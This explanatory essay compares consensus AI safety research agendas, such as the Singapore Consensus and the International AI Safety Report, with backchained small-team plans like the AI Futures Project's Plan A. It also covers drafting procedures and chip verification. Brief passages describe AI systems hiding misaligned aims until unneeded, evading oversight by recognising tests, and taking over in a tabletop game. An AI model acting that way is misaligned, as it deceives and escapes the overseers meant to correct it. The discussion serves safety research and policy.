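# Consensus priority lists and small-team requirement lists in AI safety

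## Two kinds of list and the two ways in which they differ

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, whether people cause it using AI systems or the systems cause it against their developers' wishes. People in the field often publish lists of work that remains to be done. Some lists come from large groups, whose members comment on a shared draft until they can accept it. Others come from a few people who choose an outcome and work out what is needed to reach it.

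One list of each kind appeared in July 2026. The second edition of the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities came out of a May conference of more than 100 researchers, company staff, officials and civil society representatives from 13 countries. It is meant to guide research funding, standards and cooperation between states. *AI 2040* comes from the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit, and has six named authors, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the nonprofit. It sets out Plan A, a course of action mainly for the US government, in which an international deal delays superintelligence until 2040. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, defined superintelligence for US senators as AI systems that are better than the best humans at everything, and also faster and cheaper.

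Both documents have an entry on how rivals could check each other's promises. The Singapore Consensus names five research directions that bear on every area it covers. One is hardware that would let a company, or even a state, prove it is honouring a commitment without revealing proprietary information. The matching entry in Plan A is a joint effort by the US and China, described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, locate the existing chips, and move all of them into data centres that each side can audit. Alexander calls this joint regime the plan's "linchpin".

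To agree with the Singapore entry, a reader only has to think that such hardware would be useful and deserves more research. Someone who considers a treaty with China hopeless can still agree, because the same hardware might help a company satisfy a regulator at home. To agree with Plan A, a reader has to accept much more. Plan A holds that companies will probably build smarter-than-human AI within one to ten years, that humans will not keep effective control if the present race goes on, and that China would accept a deal. According to Alexander, it also estimates that inspectors could track down 98.5% of existing chips, and that a government secretly using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. If that government needed only two years, neither side could safely keep to the deal for as long as the plan requires, and the rest of the scenario would fail.

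### Priorities, requirements and some other terms

A *priority* is an item that someone judges worth more effort than it gets, with no claim that success depends on it. A *requirement* is an item without which a given plan fails, on that plan's assumptions. Plan A, for example, requires AI companies to make all their research public so that other countries can see what they are doing and enforce the rules. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter argued for nearly the opposite, that only researchers with security clearances should have access to advanced AI knowledge, with penalties for spreading it, so that better algorithms spread slowly. The openness that Plan A requires would make the commenter's plan fail. The team itself sketches four alternatives to Plan A, and conceded in a reply in the same discussion that one of them, Plan S, "might even be better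 than Plan A".

*Backchaining* means starting from a desired outcome and repeatedly asking what must be true just before it. For the chip entry, the reasoning is roughly that the two governments can stop racing only if each can tell that the other has stopped. To tell that, each must be able to see what the other's AI chips are doing, which requires knowing where the chips are. That last requirement is concrete enough for someone to start work on. Backchaining produces a *requirement list*, which sets out what its authors say people must achieve for a stated outcome to come about.

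The *owner* of an item is the person or body that the list names to carry it out, or that exists to do so. In Plan A, the American and Chinese governments own the search for chips. A research priority often has no owner except whoever decides to work on it. *Coverage* is the share of relevant topics or steps that a list includes. It can differ greatly depending on which of the two is counted, because a list may include nearly every research topic in a field and still omit the step that everything else depends on.

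A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. An *open-weight model* is one whose developer has published its parameters, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can download the model and alter it, including by removing its safeguards. *Alignment* is defined in different ways. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) calls a system aligned when it is trying to behave as its developer intends, whether or not it succeeds. The glossary of the Singapore Consensus defines alignment as the activity of making AI meet intended behaviour, goals and values, and notes that the current emphasis tends to be on behaviour. A model that behaves well while pursuing some other aim would not be aligned under the first definition, but might count as aligned under one that looks mostly at behaviour.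 Two researchers can therefore both endorse a call for more work on alignment and have different work in mind.

### Who must accept the text, and where the items come from

The two kinds of list differ in two separate ways. One is whether a large group or a small team produced the list, and the other is whether it contains priorities or requirements.

One difference is how many people have to accept the text. The Singapore drafters sent their draft to a steering committee of 14 and to all the conference participants, and revised it over several rounds of comments. This is *consensus drafting*, in which drafters revise a shared text in rounds of feedback until the participants can accept it. Plan A has six authors, who also consulted widely among experts at AI companies, policymakers and national security specialists, but the people they consulted did not have to accept the result.

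The two kinds of list also differ in where their items come from. The Singapore Consensus draws its research proposals from recent research agendas and from the International AI Safety Report, an evidence survey backed by 29 governments. Plan A starts from a desired future.

Because the two documents differ in both respects, comparing them cannot show which difference explains any given contrast in their contents. For example, the Singapore Consensus does not propose a treaty between the US and China. Perhaps a hundred people could not have agreed on one, or perhaps the technical literature the drafters worked from contains few such proposals. A plainer explanation is a *scope rule*, a decision made before drafting about which topics a document may contain. The drafters limited the document to technical research and excluded research on AI policy.

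Documents that share one feature and differ in the other are more informative, and two AI companies have published some. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* lists open problems that the company's Alignment Science team considered important, for outside researchers who want to reduce catastrophic risk. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's approach to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) without severe harm. The paper defines severe harm as harm consequential enough to significantly harm humanity, and AGI as a system that at least matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

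| | Authors collect proposals and open problems | Authors work backward from a goal |
|---|---|---|
| **People at many institutions must accept the text** | 2026 Singapore Consensus | (none of these documents) |
| **One team or organisation must accept the text** | Anthropic | AI Futures Project; Shah and colleagues |

The top right corner is empty, but a large group could in principle fill it by agreeing on an outcome and backchaining from it together. Its members would have to agree about how soon powerful AI will arrive, what would go wrong and who could act, and people can disagree about these things while agreeing that a line of research deserves money. If the US and China negotiated the deal in Plan A, the text of that deal would belong in this corner.

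### Three documents that strain the table

Anthropic's list shows that a small team need not produce a list of requirements. The team says the list is not comprehensive and compares it to a "tasting menu". It also says that it is not necessarily working on, coordinating or supporting these directions, and that it would like to see progress on many that it lacks the capacity to pursue. The team exists to reduce the risk of mass loss of life or permanent loss of human control, but the list does not argue step by step from that goal to each item. A researcher could drop the entry on unlearning (making a model lose dangerous knowledge it has already acquired) without weakening the argument for any other entry.

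Anthropic's list is also useful because it is in the same column as the Singapore Consensus, so comparing the two comes closer to isolating the effect of having many people accept a text. The overlap is large. Both include better evaluations, monitoring of deployed models, unlearning, and methods for keeping a model's written reasoning accurate about what it is doing. The Singapore Consensus also includes screening of commercial DNA orders, trials of effects on users' mental health, and tools against sexual images made without consent, none of which appears among Anthropic's directions. I would not put much weight on this gap, because Anthropic's team was not trying to be complete.

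Google DeepMind's paper has 30 authors, five times as many as Plan A, but it presents one organisation's approach. It belongs in the right-hand column because Shah and colleagues state a goal and four assumptions, and draw consequences from each. They assume that AI will not stop at human ability, that powerful systems could plausibly arrive by 2030, that AI may speed up its own development, and that capabilities will nonetheless grow without large sudden jumps relative to the computing power and research effort invested. They infer that safety methods should be quick to put in place because powerful systems may arrive by 2030, so they favour methods that fit easily into the current way of training models. They also infer that they can test their methods as they go, and need not prepare now for arbitrarily capable systems, because they assume there will be no large jumps.

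Yet few of the resulting items are strictly required. In the plan against misalignment, developers try to train an aligned model, and in case the training fails, they also treat the model as an untrusted insider and surround it with monitoring and access controls. Each defence is there partly to make up for failures in the other, so the plan can still work, at least for a while, if one fails, but not if both do. Backchaining can therefore produce a set of partial substitutes as easily as a list of indispensable steps.

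The comparison with Plan A also shows how much the choice of measures depends on the intended owner, because each group backchained to things that its owner could do. Both groups take seriously the possibility of very powerful AI within a few years. Shah and colleagues respond with measures that a company can apply to its own models, while the AI Futures Project responds with a deal between governments to gain time. The main problem in Plan A is the race between companies. Shah and colleagues would class this as a structural risk, which they define as a harm that arises among several people, organisations or AI systems and that a change in one person's conduct or one system's safeguards would not have prevented. They leave structural risks out of scope, partly because these are much harder for an AI developer to address and often call for new norms or institutions.

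The survey by Anwar and colleagues is hard to place in a row of the table. Its 42 authors come from universities and research institutes in several countries, so it is a *joint document*, one that many people from many institutions have written or reviewed, whether or not it claims consensus. But it has no consensus procedure. The title page credits 14 authors with major contributions and 16 with an advisory role, which gives little indication of who could have kept a sentence out. The rows are meant to track that power to block, and the number of authors is a poor measure of it. The survey fits the left-hand column, but its row is uncertain.

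It also has features of both a priority list and a requirement list. Anwar and colleagues identify 18 challenges and pose more than 200 research questions, each roughly large enough for a dissertation, chiefly for machine learning researchers who are new to the area. They call the challenges foundational because assuring the safety of large language models "would be highly difficult" without overcoming them. This is close to a claim of necessity, though it isn't tied to a particular plan. They also preferred challenges that are ripe for research and not speculative. An essential but speculative problem may therefore have been left out, so solving all 18 challenges would not guarantee that the work was finished.

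These differences don't come simply from different people having different opinions, since the same person may well write one kind of list in one setting and the other kind elsewhere. Stephen Casper, a lead writer of the 2026 Singapore Consensus, was a major contributor to the 2024 survey, and Samuel Albanie is an author of both the survey and the Google DeepMind paper.

### Two claims about joint drafting

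Joint drafting might be expected to broaden coverage, because a hundred people from companies, safety institutes, universities and civil society know of problems that six people would miss. The Singapore Consensus does range from cyberattacks to child safety. But participants can't add a topic that a scope rule excludes, however many of them there are. Whether joint drafting broadens coverage may also depend on what is counted. A joint document could cover many more research topics than a small team's list but fewer of the steps that lead to a safe outcome.

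The other claim is that joint drafting hides disagreement about what is most necessary. *Hidden disagreement* is a difference of view among contributors that a reader cannot infer from the published text. The Singapore drafters report a high level of expert agreement and set out priorities for seven policy areas side by side. Their contributors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, along with academics and campaigners. They may agree about what matters most, or only about what to print. The text would look the same in either case, so testing the claim requires outside evidence, such as what the contributors write under their own names.

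Small teams also write to win acceptance. Alexander reports on Astral Codex Ten that the AI Futures Project feared its ideas about dividing up galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington, so it kept them out of the main scenario and put them in an epilogue and a supplement. Readers can still find those ideas, but it would be harder to find any differences among the six authors over which steps Plan A needs most.

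## How the large joint documents reach agreement

Usman Anwar's 2024 survey has 42 authors, and the latest editions of the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus each credit more than 100 people. How far the people listed can be assumed to agree with the text depends on who wrote the draft, who could comment on it and who decided what to do with the comments. The three groups handled these steps differently.

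### The 2024 survey: choosing what few people dispute

Besides the major contributors and the advisers, Anwar had 11 co-authors with no stated role. Before writing began, Anwar discussed the idea and the first outlines with ten other researchers, and at least 19 more people later commented on a draft. The authors, not the commenters, took responsibility for all errors and omissions. Referees for *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, the journal that published the survey in September 2024, also reviewed it.

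Readers normally assume that academic co-authors, unlike commenters, endorse the paper. A co-author who disliked a passage could argue for a change or withdraw, but Anwar and colleagues do not describe a vote or a right of veto.

To be included, a challenge had to be foundational, and the authors favoured challenges that were ready for research, not speculative, and relevant to harms from current and forthcoming models.

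One challenge that passed is in-context learning, a model's ability to learn a new task from examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters. Developers who do not understand how this works cannot easily predict how a prompt will change a model's behaviour after release, or whether it will get round the safeguards. Researchers can also start on the problem now, because they have two rival explanations to test. The model may match the prompt against patterns it learned in training, or it may have acquired something like a learning algorithm in training, which it runs on whatever the prompt contains.

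In their limitations section, Anwar and colleagues describe the challenges they chose as "imminent, and relatively undisputed". For speculative challenges, they refer readers to two other works, one of them by Andrew Critch and David Krueger. Krueger is also the survey's last-named author, so at least one of its authors had thought such challenges worth writing about at length. Anwar and colleagues thus chose challenges partly by how little people dispute them, which is a separate matter from how important they are. If a list includes only what few people dispute, its authors will seem to agree even if they are deeply divided about what they left out.

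The authors also admit narrower gaps. They covered only language models and left out image generators, recommender systems and robots, along with several lines of research that do not start from language models, such as work on systems whose safety people can prove mathematically. Thirteen of the 18 challenges are purely technical, while the other five also concern society, and there the authors leaned towards aspects that research could address. They concede that their discussion of governance is biased towards the US, Europe and China, and that progress in AI may solve some of the challenges or make others much more urgent.

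The paper lists open questions under each challenge, which also made it easier for 42 people to sign. People can agree that a question is worth a dissertation while disagreeing about the answer. One of the questions is "Should governing bodies aim to moderate the pace of progress in AI?" A co-author who wanted governments to slow AI down and a co-author who thought this would be a disaster could both put their names to that question, though they could not both have signed a recommendation on the same subject.

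Anwar and colleagues wrote partly to answer a worry among academics that only people with enormous resources could still do important machine learning research. They also contrast their paper, written by a mix of academics, with the safety agendas of leading AI companies, which they say mainly follow the directions each company champions. Both points help explain why they give so much weight to whether a problem is ready for research, since a problem that only a government could tackle would be a poor dissertation topic, however urgent it was.

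### The International AI Safety Report: the chair has the last word

The International AI Safety Report has much more formal rules, because governments asked for it. In November 2023, countries at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, agreed to support a shared scientific report on advanced AI. The UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, to chair it. The rules date from February 2024 and are in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). In a press release, the UK government said good practice at bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had inspired the rules.

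Under these rules the chair appoints the writers and a group of senior advisers. Each country that attended the summit nominates one member of an Expert Advisory Panel, and so does the United Nations. The panel meets at least twice during the work on each report and comments on drafts. The chair, with help from a secretariat, then tries to bring the panel members to a consensus. If they cannot agree, the chair decides. The panel also sees a near-final version, and any member who still disagrees can have the disagreement noted in a footnote or an appendix.

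A panel member can therefore record a disagreement but cannot block a sentence. Ireland's nominee did so as early as the interim report of May 2024, titled *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. Bengio (2024) chaired the report, and 75 experts contributed to it. On a page headed "Differing views", the nominee objected to the report's tone and to things it left out.

Neither of the full editions, from January 2025 and February 2026, has a heading for dissenting views, but contributors to the first still disagreed. Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, introduced that edition as the work of 96 experts, and the contributors write that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". Panel members may have decided that their objections were too small for a formal note, or the writers may have changed the text to address them. The option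 to record dissent seems to remain. The UK government wrote the 2024 rules for the first report only, but its web page for the *International AI Safety Report* (2024), last updated in July 2025, still includes the offer to note dissenting views.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe a writing team of more than 30 people and two stages of review for the 2026 edition. Outside specialists read early drafts. A consolidated draft then goes to the advisory panel, the senior advisers, and organisations from civil society and industry, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The writers consider the comments and use them "where appropriate", so the decision is theirs. The advisory panel "provided technical feedback only", according to the same edition.

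Bengio and colleagues state that the independent writing team "jointly had full discretion" over the content, while the 2024 rules give the chair the final decision on the report's scope, the choice of writers and the wording. The two statements are consistent if "full discretion" means freedom from outside control. On that reading, no government or company could insist on a sentence, but the chair could settle disagreements among the writers.

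Contributors commit to rather little by appearing in the report. According to the disclaimer in the 2025 edition, the report "does not represent the views of the Chair", of any individual writer or adviser, or of any government that supported it. Bengio, as Chair, has ultimate responsibility for the text, but it is formally not his opinion. The 2026 disclaimer is slightly weaker, with "does not necessarily represent". Writers help to synthesise the evidence and share credit for the result, panel members give technical comments, and governments nominate panel members, but none of them endorses a policy by doing so.

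#### How 33 governments became 29

The number of governments said to back the Safety Report varies by document. The 2025 Singapore Consensus gives the number as 33, and the report's 2026 edition gives it as 29. Only one government left, although the numbers differ by four.

The panel for the January 2025 report had nominees from 30 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body for economic policy. These add up to 33, so the larger figure seems to count the three organisations as governments. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), a notice on Bengio's website about the 2026 edition, gives the number of nations as 29 and names the three organisations separately. The country lists in the two editions show that the United States is the one missing from the 2026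 edition.

The US left late in the process. In July 2025 the panel list for the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* still included Abby Warren, a lawyer at the US Department of Commerce. Two shorter updates appeared that autumn, both titled *International AI Safety Report 2025*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) in October and by Bengio and colleagues in November. Both refer to a panel from 30 countries. By February 2026 the US had left, and Bengio confirmed that American officials had commented on earlier versions and then declined to sign the final one. It is unclear whether they objected to the content or were withdrawing from international agreements in general, as the US did elsewhere that winter.

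The report carries a disclaimer that its text does not represent governments' views, yet one government still kept its name off. Presumably officials expected readers to treat a country's name as a sign of support anyway. The report was published despite the refusal, which could have blocked it if the procedure had required every country to approve.

#### Why the report has no list of priorities

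The 2024 rules require the report to be neutral on policy, and neither full edition makes policy recommendations. The rule explains why they propose no laws, but it does not fully explain why they list no research priorities, since a call for more research on a topic need not be a policy recommendation.

A better explanation is that the writers ask what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how people can manage those risks, and they answer each question with claims about evidence. In the 2026 edition, for example, Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of advanced models in 2025, and a sceptical reader could look up the plans. To rank one line of research above another, the writers would also have to compare quite different harms and judge how likely each line was to succeed and how much money it already had, and studies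 can inform such judgements but not settle them.

Each section of the 2026 edition notes gaps in the evidence to guide future research, which is the closest the edition comes to a research agenda. One gap is how far the need for materials and equipment still holds back people who want biological or chemical weapons. Another is how AI will affect employment, where economists disagree about the size of the effect. A researcher could build a project on either, but identifying the gaps does not show a funder which to fill first.

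Bengio did name a priority once, in his own "Chair's note" near the front of the 2025 edition. After the writers had finished in December 2024, OpenAI shared test results for a model called o3 that were much better than those of earlier models in programming and scientific reasoning. Bengio wrote that producing evidence on what such trends meant for safety would be "an urgent priority for AI research" in the following weeks and months.

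### The Singapore Consensus: a draft and several rounds of comment

The Singapore Consensus is partly meant to cover what the Safety Report leaves out. In its 2026 edition, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues call it "an agenda-focused complement" to that report.

An Expert Planning Committee of eight people prepared a consultation draft for the first edition of the *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025). Six members were from universities and two, Bengio and Tegan Maharaj, were from the research institute Mila. The committee took proposals from the Safety Report and at least 13 other sources, including Anwar's survey and work by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The draft went to everyone attending a conference in Singapore on 26 April 2025, and the participants commented in writing and in person. Five writing coordinators, two of them from the Singapore government's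 Infocomm Media Development Authority, worked on the text through several rounds of changes.

Participants could suggest additions, but they started from topics the committee had selected, and the committee had started from other people's selections. Anwar's preference for undisputed challenges may therefore have shaped the Singapore text before any participant saw it.

The documents also share contributors. Bengio advised on Anwar's survey, chairs the Safety Report and sat on both Singapore committees. Stephen Casper worked on the survey, was a writer for both full editions of the Safety Report, was a writing coordinator for the first Singapore Consensus and worked on the 2026 edition. A research recommendation that appears in all these documents is therefore weaker evidence of wide agreement than one made by groups with no members or sources in common.

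#### How the drafters avoided some arguments

Song and colleagues left AI policy research out of scope, so participants did not have to agree about regulation. They also took what they call a humble approach to definitions. Researchers had been using the same terms in incompatible ways, and a hundred people could have spent the whole conference debating the meaning of "alignment" alone. The drafters wrote a glossary that only states how they use each term. They made "no claims whatsoever" that their definitions were better than others, so participants who preferred different ones had no reason to object.

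The drafters also look for *areas of mutual interest*, meaning research that competitors could share with little disadvantage to themselves. They compare this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete to sell aircraft but exchange safety information because a crash harms the whole industry. In AI, their examples include ways to verify commitments, standards for managing risk, and thresholds at which a risk becomes unacceptable. This gave staff of rival companies, and officials of rival countries, a reason to support the same item. However, the items they can most easily share may not be the ones that would reduce risk most. A safety method that also made a company's products much better might be more valuable, but the company would have more reason to keep it to itself.

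*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* aims to synthesise "points of broad consensus among diverse researchers". The Singapore Conference on AI's official web page for the document describes the need for research areas that are "broadly agreed to be valuable". This standard is easy to meet, because most participants could consider 30 areas valuable even if each had a different favourite.

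Contributors to the 2025 edition took part in their individual capacities, and their views "do not necessarily reflect those of their affiliated organisations". Having an OpenAI employee among the contributors therefore does not commit OpenAI to funding anything.

#### What changed in 2026

| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| **Conference** | 26 April 2025 | 18–19 May 2026 |
| **Participants** | More than 100, from 11 countries | More than 100, from 13 countries |
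| **Committee** | 8 people, who prepared the draft | 14 people, who received the draft for comment |
| **Writing coordinators** | 5 | 7, including 3 lead writers |
| **Main areas** | Risk assessment, development, control | The same three and societal resilience |
| **Separate list of top priorities** | None | Three critical priorities, and the most urgent research in each of seven policy areas |
| **Companion report** | None | Ten principles for managing risks from AI agents |

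All eight members of the 2025 committee stayed on, and six people joined them. The new members included an official of the Infocomm Media Development Authority and a representative of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so the committee was no longer almost entirely academic. It also commented on the text instead of drafting it, because the 2026 version began as an update of the existing document.

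The participants changed far more than the committee. Only about a fifth of the individual contributors to the 2026 edition had also contributed in 2025. The new participants inherited most of the document's structure, and it is hard to know how many of them would have arranged it this way from scratch. But a second group of a hundred people looked at the same basic scheme and evidently found it usable.

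The structure changed less than it appears from the table. The 2025 edition already covered societal resilience (preparing society for the failures and misuse that safeguards do not prevent) in the last part of its chapter on control. The 2026 edition gives it its own chapter, with sections on monitoring the wider AI ecosystem, responding to incidents, and infrastructure for *AI agents*, AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with little or no human oversight. The drafters argue that the growing number of incidents shows that prevention alone is not enough.

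Singling out three priorities as critical is a bigger departure, because it puts some items above others:

- preventing and withstanding misuse, particularly cyberattacks, sexual images made without consent, and help with biological or chemical weapons;
- safety for open-weight models, which the drafters estimate are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models, depending on the ability in question;
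- testing, alignment and control methods that still work on AI systems that resist oversight, for instance by recognising when someone is testing them.

Each of the three critical priorities is broad enough that people who disagree substantially can support it. The priorities' cross-references lead to parts of all four main chapters, so a researcher on almost any topic could claim to be working on something critical. They do exclude some topics, such as psychological harm to users, even though it is one of the document's seven policy areas and the drafters report that chatbots have been involved in suicides.

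Bengio and colleagues call the three critical "given developments over the last year", which leaves open whether they would matter most over the next ten years. This probably made the choice easier to accept. A participant mainly worried about a distant danger could agree that recent incidents had made misuse more pressing without changing their view of what matters most in the long run.

The seven policy areas are meant to help officials decide what to fund, what standards to develop and where countries could coordinate. For each area, the drafters explain what is at stake and list the research that experts judge most urgent. They do not rank the areas, and they do not always see missing research as the main obstacle. On child safety, they write that the science is comparatively mature and that the main need is for developers to standardise and adopt safeguards that others cannot easily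 remove.

The companion report extends the exercise from research to practice. Its ten principles for AI agents include giving an agent only the access it needs, keeping records that others can audit, and making sure people can interrupt it. The drafters used information from leading developers. They acknowledge that the evidence is much better for some principles than for others, and that there is particular uncertainty about systems in which many agents interact.

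### Unanimity, absence of objection and editorial judgement

People use the word "consensus" for several different procedures. One way to tell them apart is by what happens when a single participant objects.

If a group requires unanimity, everyone has to approve the text, so a single objection forces the group to change the passage or publish nothing. If it requires only that nobody object, an objection has the same effect, but silence counts as acceptance. People may keep silent because they agree, because they don't care much, or because they never read that chapter. If an editor decides after consultation, they consider the objection but can print the passage anyway.

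None of the three documents required unanimity. The Safety Report relies on editorial judgement after consultation. The rules require the chair to seek consensus on the panel, but the work can proceed without it.

Anwar's survey also rests on editorial judgement, in this case its co-authors'. Each of them could presumably have refused to appear on the paper, so none objected to publishing it as a whole. That is much weaker than having no objection to any of the 18 challenges, let alone to any of the more than 200 questions. A specialist in computer security, for example, may have had no opinion about the questions on economic inequality.

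The Singapore Consensus is harder to classify. Its process comes closest to an absence of objection, because every participant received the draft and had several chances to object. But a "broad" consensus can allow a few objections, and neither edition describes a final vote, a sign-off by each participant or a threshold for what counts as broad. The process therefore also relied on editorial judgement about whether a critical comment showed that an item lacked support or only that one person disliked it.

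*UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), a proposal published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative for a scientific panel at the United Nations, would have an advisory council aim for consensus on the final report and use a two-thirds majority vote if it could not reach one. Each change the council made to the wording would need the same majority. Readers would then know that at least two-thirds of the council had supported the report, a figure they do not have for the Singapore Consensus.

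## Working backward from a safe outcome to a list of requirements

The AI Futures Project chose the items in Plan A by working backward from the outcome it wants, rather than by asking what a hundred participants would accept. A reader who doubts an item can therefore trace how it leads, through each later step, to that outcome.

Backchaining is simple to describe as a procedure:

1. Choose an outcome and describe it well enough for people to tell whether it has happened.
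2. State the assumptions, especially about how soon things will happen and what the people involved are able and willing to do.
3. Ask what must be true just before the outcome.
4. Ask the same about each answer, and stop on reaching a job that some particular person or body could start now.
5. Go back along the chain and look for steps that everyone took for granted.

The questions have no definite answers without the assumptions, which are easy to skip. For example, what researchers must do before anyone can trust a superintelligent AI depends on whether they have three months or ten years. Working backward also means continuing until each requirement is a task someone could start next Monday, so "verifying the deal" has to be broken down into tasks such as building a device that shows whether a chip is training a model.

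A plan written in general terms can read well even when steps are missing. In *Plan A: Suggestions for Further Work*, Thomas Larsen (2026) argues that hidden difficulties and contradictions are more likely in a plan that nobody has played out concretely even once. Larsen and his Plan A co-authors use a test they call *scenario scrutiny*, in which someone tries to write a detailed, plausible story of a proposal succeeding and notes where it becomes hard to write. The AI Futures Project thinks most AI policy proposals fail this test, which is why it wrote Plan A as a year-by-year story running to 2040.

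The team also runs tabletop exercises in which people act out possible futures as presidents, companies and AIs. Kokotajlo described these in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 podcast interview with the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours. (*AI 2027* was the team's previous scenario, which predicted either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.) Roughly ten of about 100 exercises began with the US and China already interested in something like Plan A.

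In one of those ten games, the players limited how much computing power (*compute*) companies could use for AI, but nobody could see what the companies did with it. The players kept tightening the limit, so few people could work with advanced models and alignment research made little progress. A few years later a new administration lifted the limit, companies rushed to superintelligence, and misaligned AIs took over. Ten games in which the players decide what happens are a poor basis for estimating probabilities. But the game did show that a slowdown only helps if people can do alignment research while it lasts, a requirement that is easy to leave out.

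### From a safe handover back to a chip factory

Plan A starts from an outcome in which superintelligence exists and a safe handover takes place in about 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan is based on the view that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down enough for the world to be ready. By the time of the handover, in the scenario, people are very sure that the most capable AIs are aligned, and they give those AIs the final say over a few decisions that could end in disaster, such as launching nuclear weapons. Human leaders keep control of ordinary policy, as Alexander describes it.

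**A safe handover needs time for alignment research.** Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a few months would not be enough, for several reasons. A misaligned AI that understood its situation could hide its aims until it no longer needed to, so researchers cannot rely on repeatedly testing a system and fixing the problems they see. Developers may have to stop and redo training more than once on the way to superintelligence. Making a system safe may also require extra money, compute and time, much as seat belts and airbags add to the price of a car.

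Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could solve alignment in a decade by themselves, so Plan A relies on AI labour. In the mid-2030s the participating countries pause AI development when AIs are about as capable as the best human experts. They monitor and contain these AIs while using them for alignment research. Kokotajlo finds it plausible that a billion such AIs, thinking a hundred times faster than people, could solve the problem in a few years if they were aligned and not deceiving anyone. Earlier research therefore has to make the AIs trustworthy enough to do this work.

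**Gaining a decade would require both the US and China to slow down.** The authors assume that the US could gain only a few months by itself. In what they call Plan C, the US slows down a little, but never enough for China to overtake it. In Plan B, the US also tries to hold China back, possibly by sabotage. In Plan D, the companies simply race. None of the three plans provides a decade.

A deal with China might work, and the authors think China could plausibly agree to one. Its leaders also worry about social disruption and loss of control, and because China is behind in AI, an enforced tie would improve its position. In the scenario, the two countries make the deal in 2029 and stop all AI development for about six months while they set up inspections. They then allow progress up to a capability ceiling, which both raise at the same rate.

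Plan S ("shut it all down") would stop development for much longer. The authors mostly prefer Plan A because they expect any deal to decay and want the world to use the time well before then. Alexander points out that the main nuclear arms treaties between the US and Russia lasted a few decades, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely two years. Kokotajlo said that good evidence for stable deals lasting decades would be a strong argument for something closer to Plan S.

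**A slowdown needs verification** because each government assumes the other will cheat if it can. Inspectors have to establish that known data centres are doing only what their owners declare, and that there are no large ones they don't know about.

Plan A deals with the known data centres by requiring companies to publish their research. Companies would post logs of the work as it happens but keep conversations with customers private. Kokotajlo prefers this to monthly visits by government auditors, because a company could behave well during a visit and then go unobserved for a month. It could also pass off dangerous training as harmless alignment research if the auditor lacked the expertise to recognise it. Public logs would also let rival companies and foreign governments look for violations, which they have a strong incentive to do.

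**Verification needs known chip locations and a controlled supply.** Publishing the logs of known data centres does not reveal a secret one. Plan A has governments account for the chips instead of searching for secret buildings. Only a few companies can design advanced AI chips and only a few factories can make them, all in the US, China or places where one of the two has great influence. The two governments would tell the factories to supply only licensed customers and would send inspectors to check.

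They would also have to find the chips that companies already own. Kokotajlo estimates that about 99% of the compute useful for AI progress is in large data centres. Some of these use as much electricity as a power plant produces, which makes them hard to hide. Inspectors could trace most of the remaining chips through the manufacturers' sales records.

#### What someone could start now

Working backward this far leads to tasks that people can start without a treaty. Kokotajlo suggests that the US government hire people who can evaluate AI models, either enforce its limits on chip exports or repeal them, and tell its intelligence agencies to find out where AI chips are. Engineers could build monitoring devices, as well as kits that let an existing data centre keep serving customers but not run large training jobs. Kokotajlo puts the cost of the first hardware at several billion dollars, plus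 perhaps 0.1% to 1% on the price of each new data centre.

When the interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, remarked that Plan A required technology that did not yet exist at scale, Kokotajlo disagreed, saying that inspectors could go to every large data centre today and check by hand that the machines are cold and unplugged. That would be extremely expensive, because the machines would earn nothing during the six to 18 months that a crash programme might need to build the new equipment. The plan therefore needs some way to tell that the other side has stopped, and the new equipment would make this much cheaper.

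Another requirement came from asking what would happen if the deal collapsed. Companies would keep building data centres during the slowdown. Kokotajlo's example is a company that is a year away from superintelligence when the deal begins in 2029. If the deal failed in 2033, the extra compute might let that company get there in about a month. The world could therefore be in more danger when the deal ended than when it began.

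Plan A would let each country destroy the data centres that the other builds after the deal starts. The chips could need a regular code from the rival government to keep working. Or each country could build in a third country where its rival could seize the site. For example, the US could build in Mongolia and China in Canada. Plan A calls this "mutually assured compute destruction". The aim is to make the destruction too costly for any government to carry out over a tariff, but not so violent that it would start a world war.

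### How hidden chips limit the length of the deal

The authors estimate that inspectors would miss 1.5% of existing chips, which would limit the deal to somewhat more than a decade. Alexander applies the estimate to each country separately, so a government that cheated as much as possible would have 1.5% of its own chips to work with.

In one branch of the scenario, China runs a secret AI project beneath a hydroelectric power station. The project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip used as a unit of compute), while the world has about 200 million. In the discussion under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a 2026 essay by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, one of the scenario's authors wrote that a secret project would have about 30 times less compute than the leading companies had before the deal. By that ratio, a leading company had the equivalent of about 15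 million H100s. About half of the world's 200 million go to AI research in the scenario, enough for six or seven companies of that size, so the figures are at least consistent with one another.

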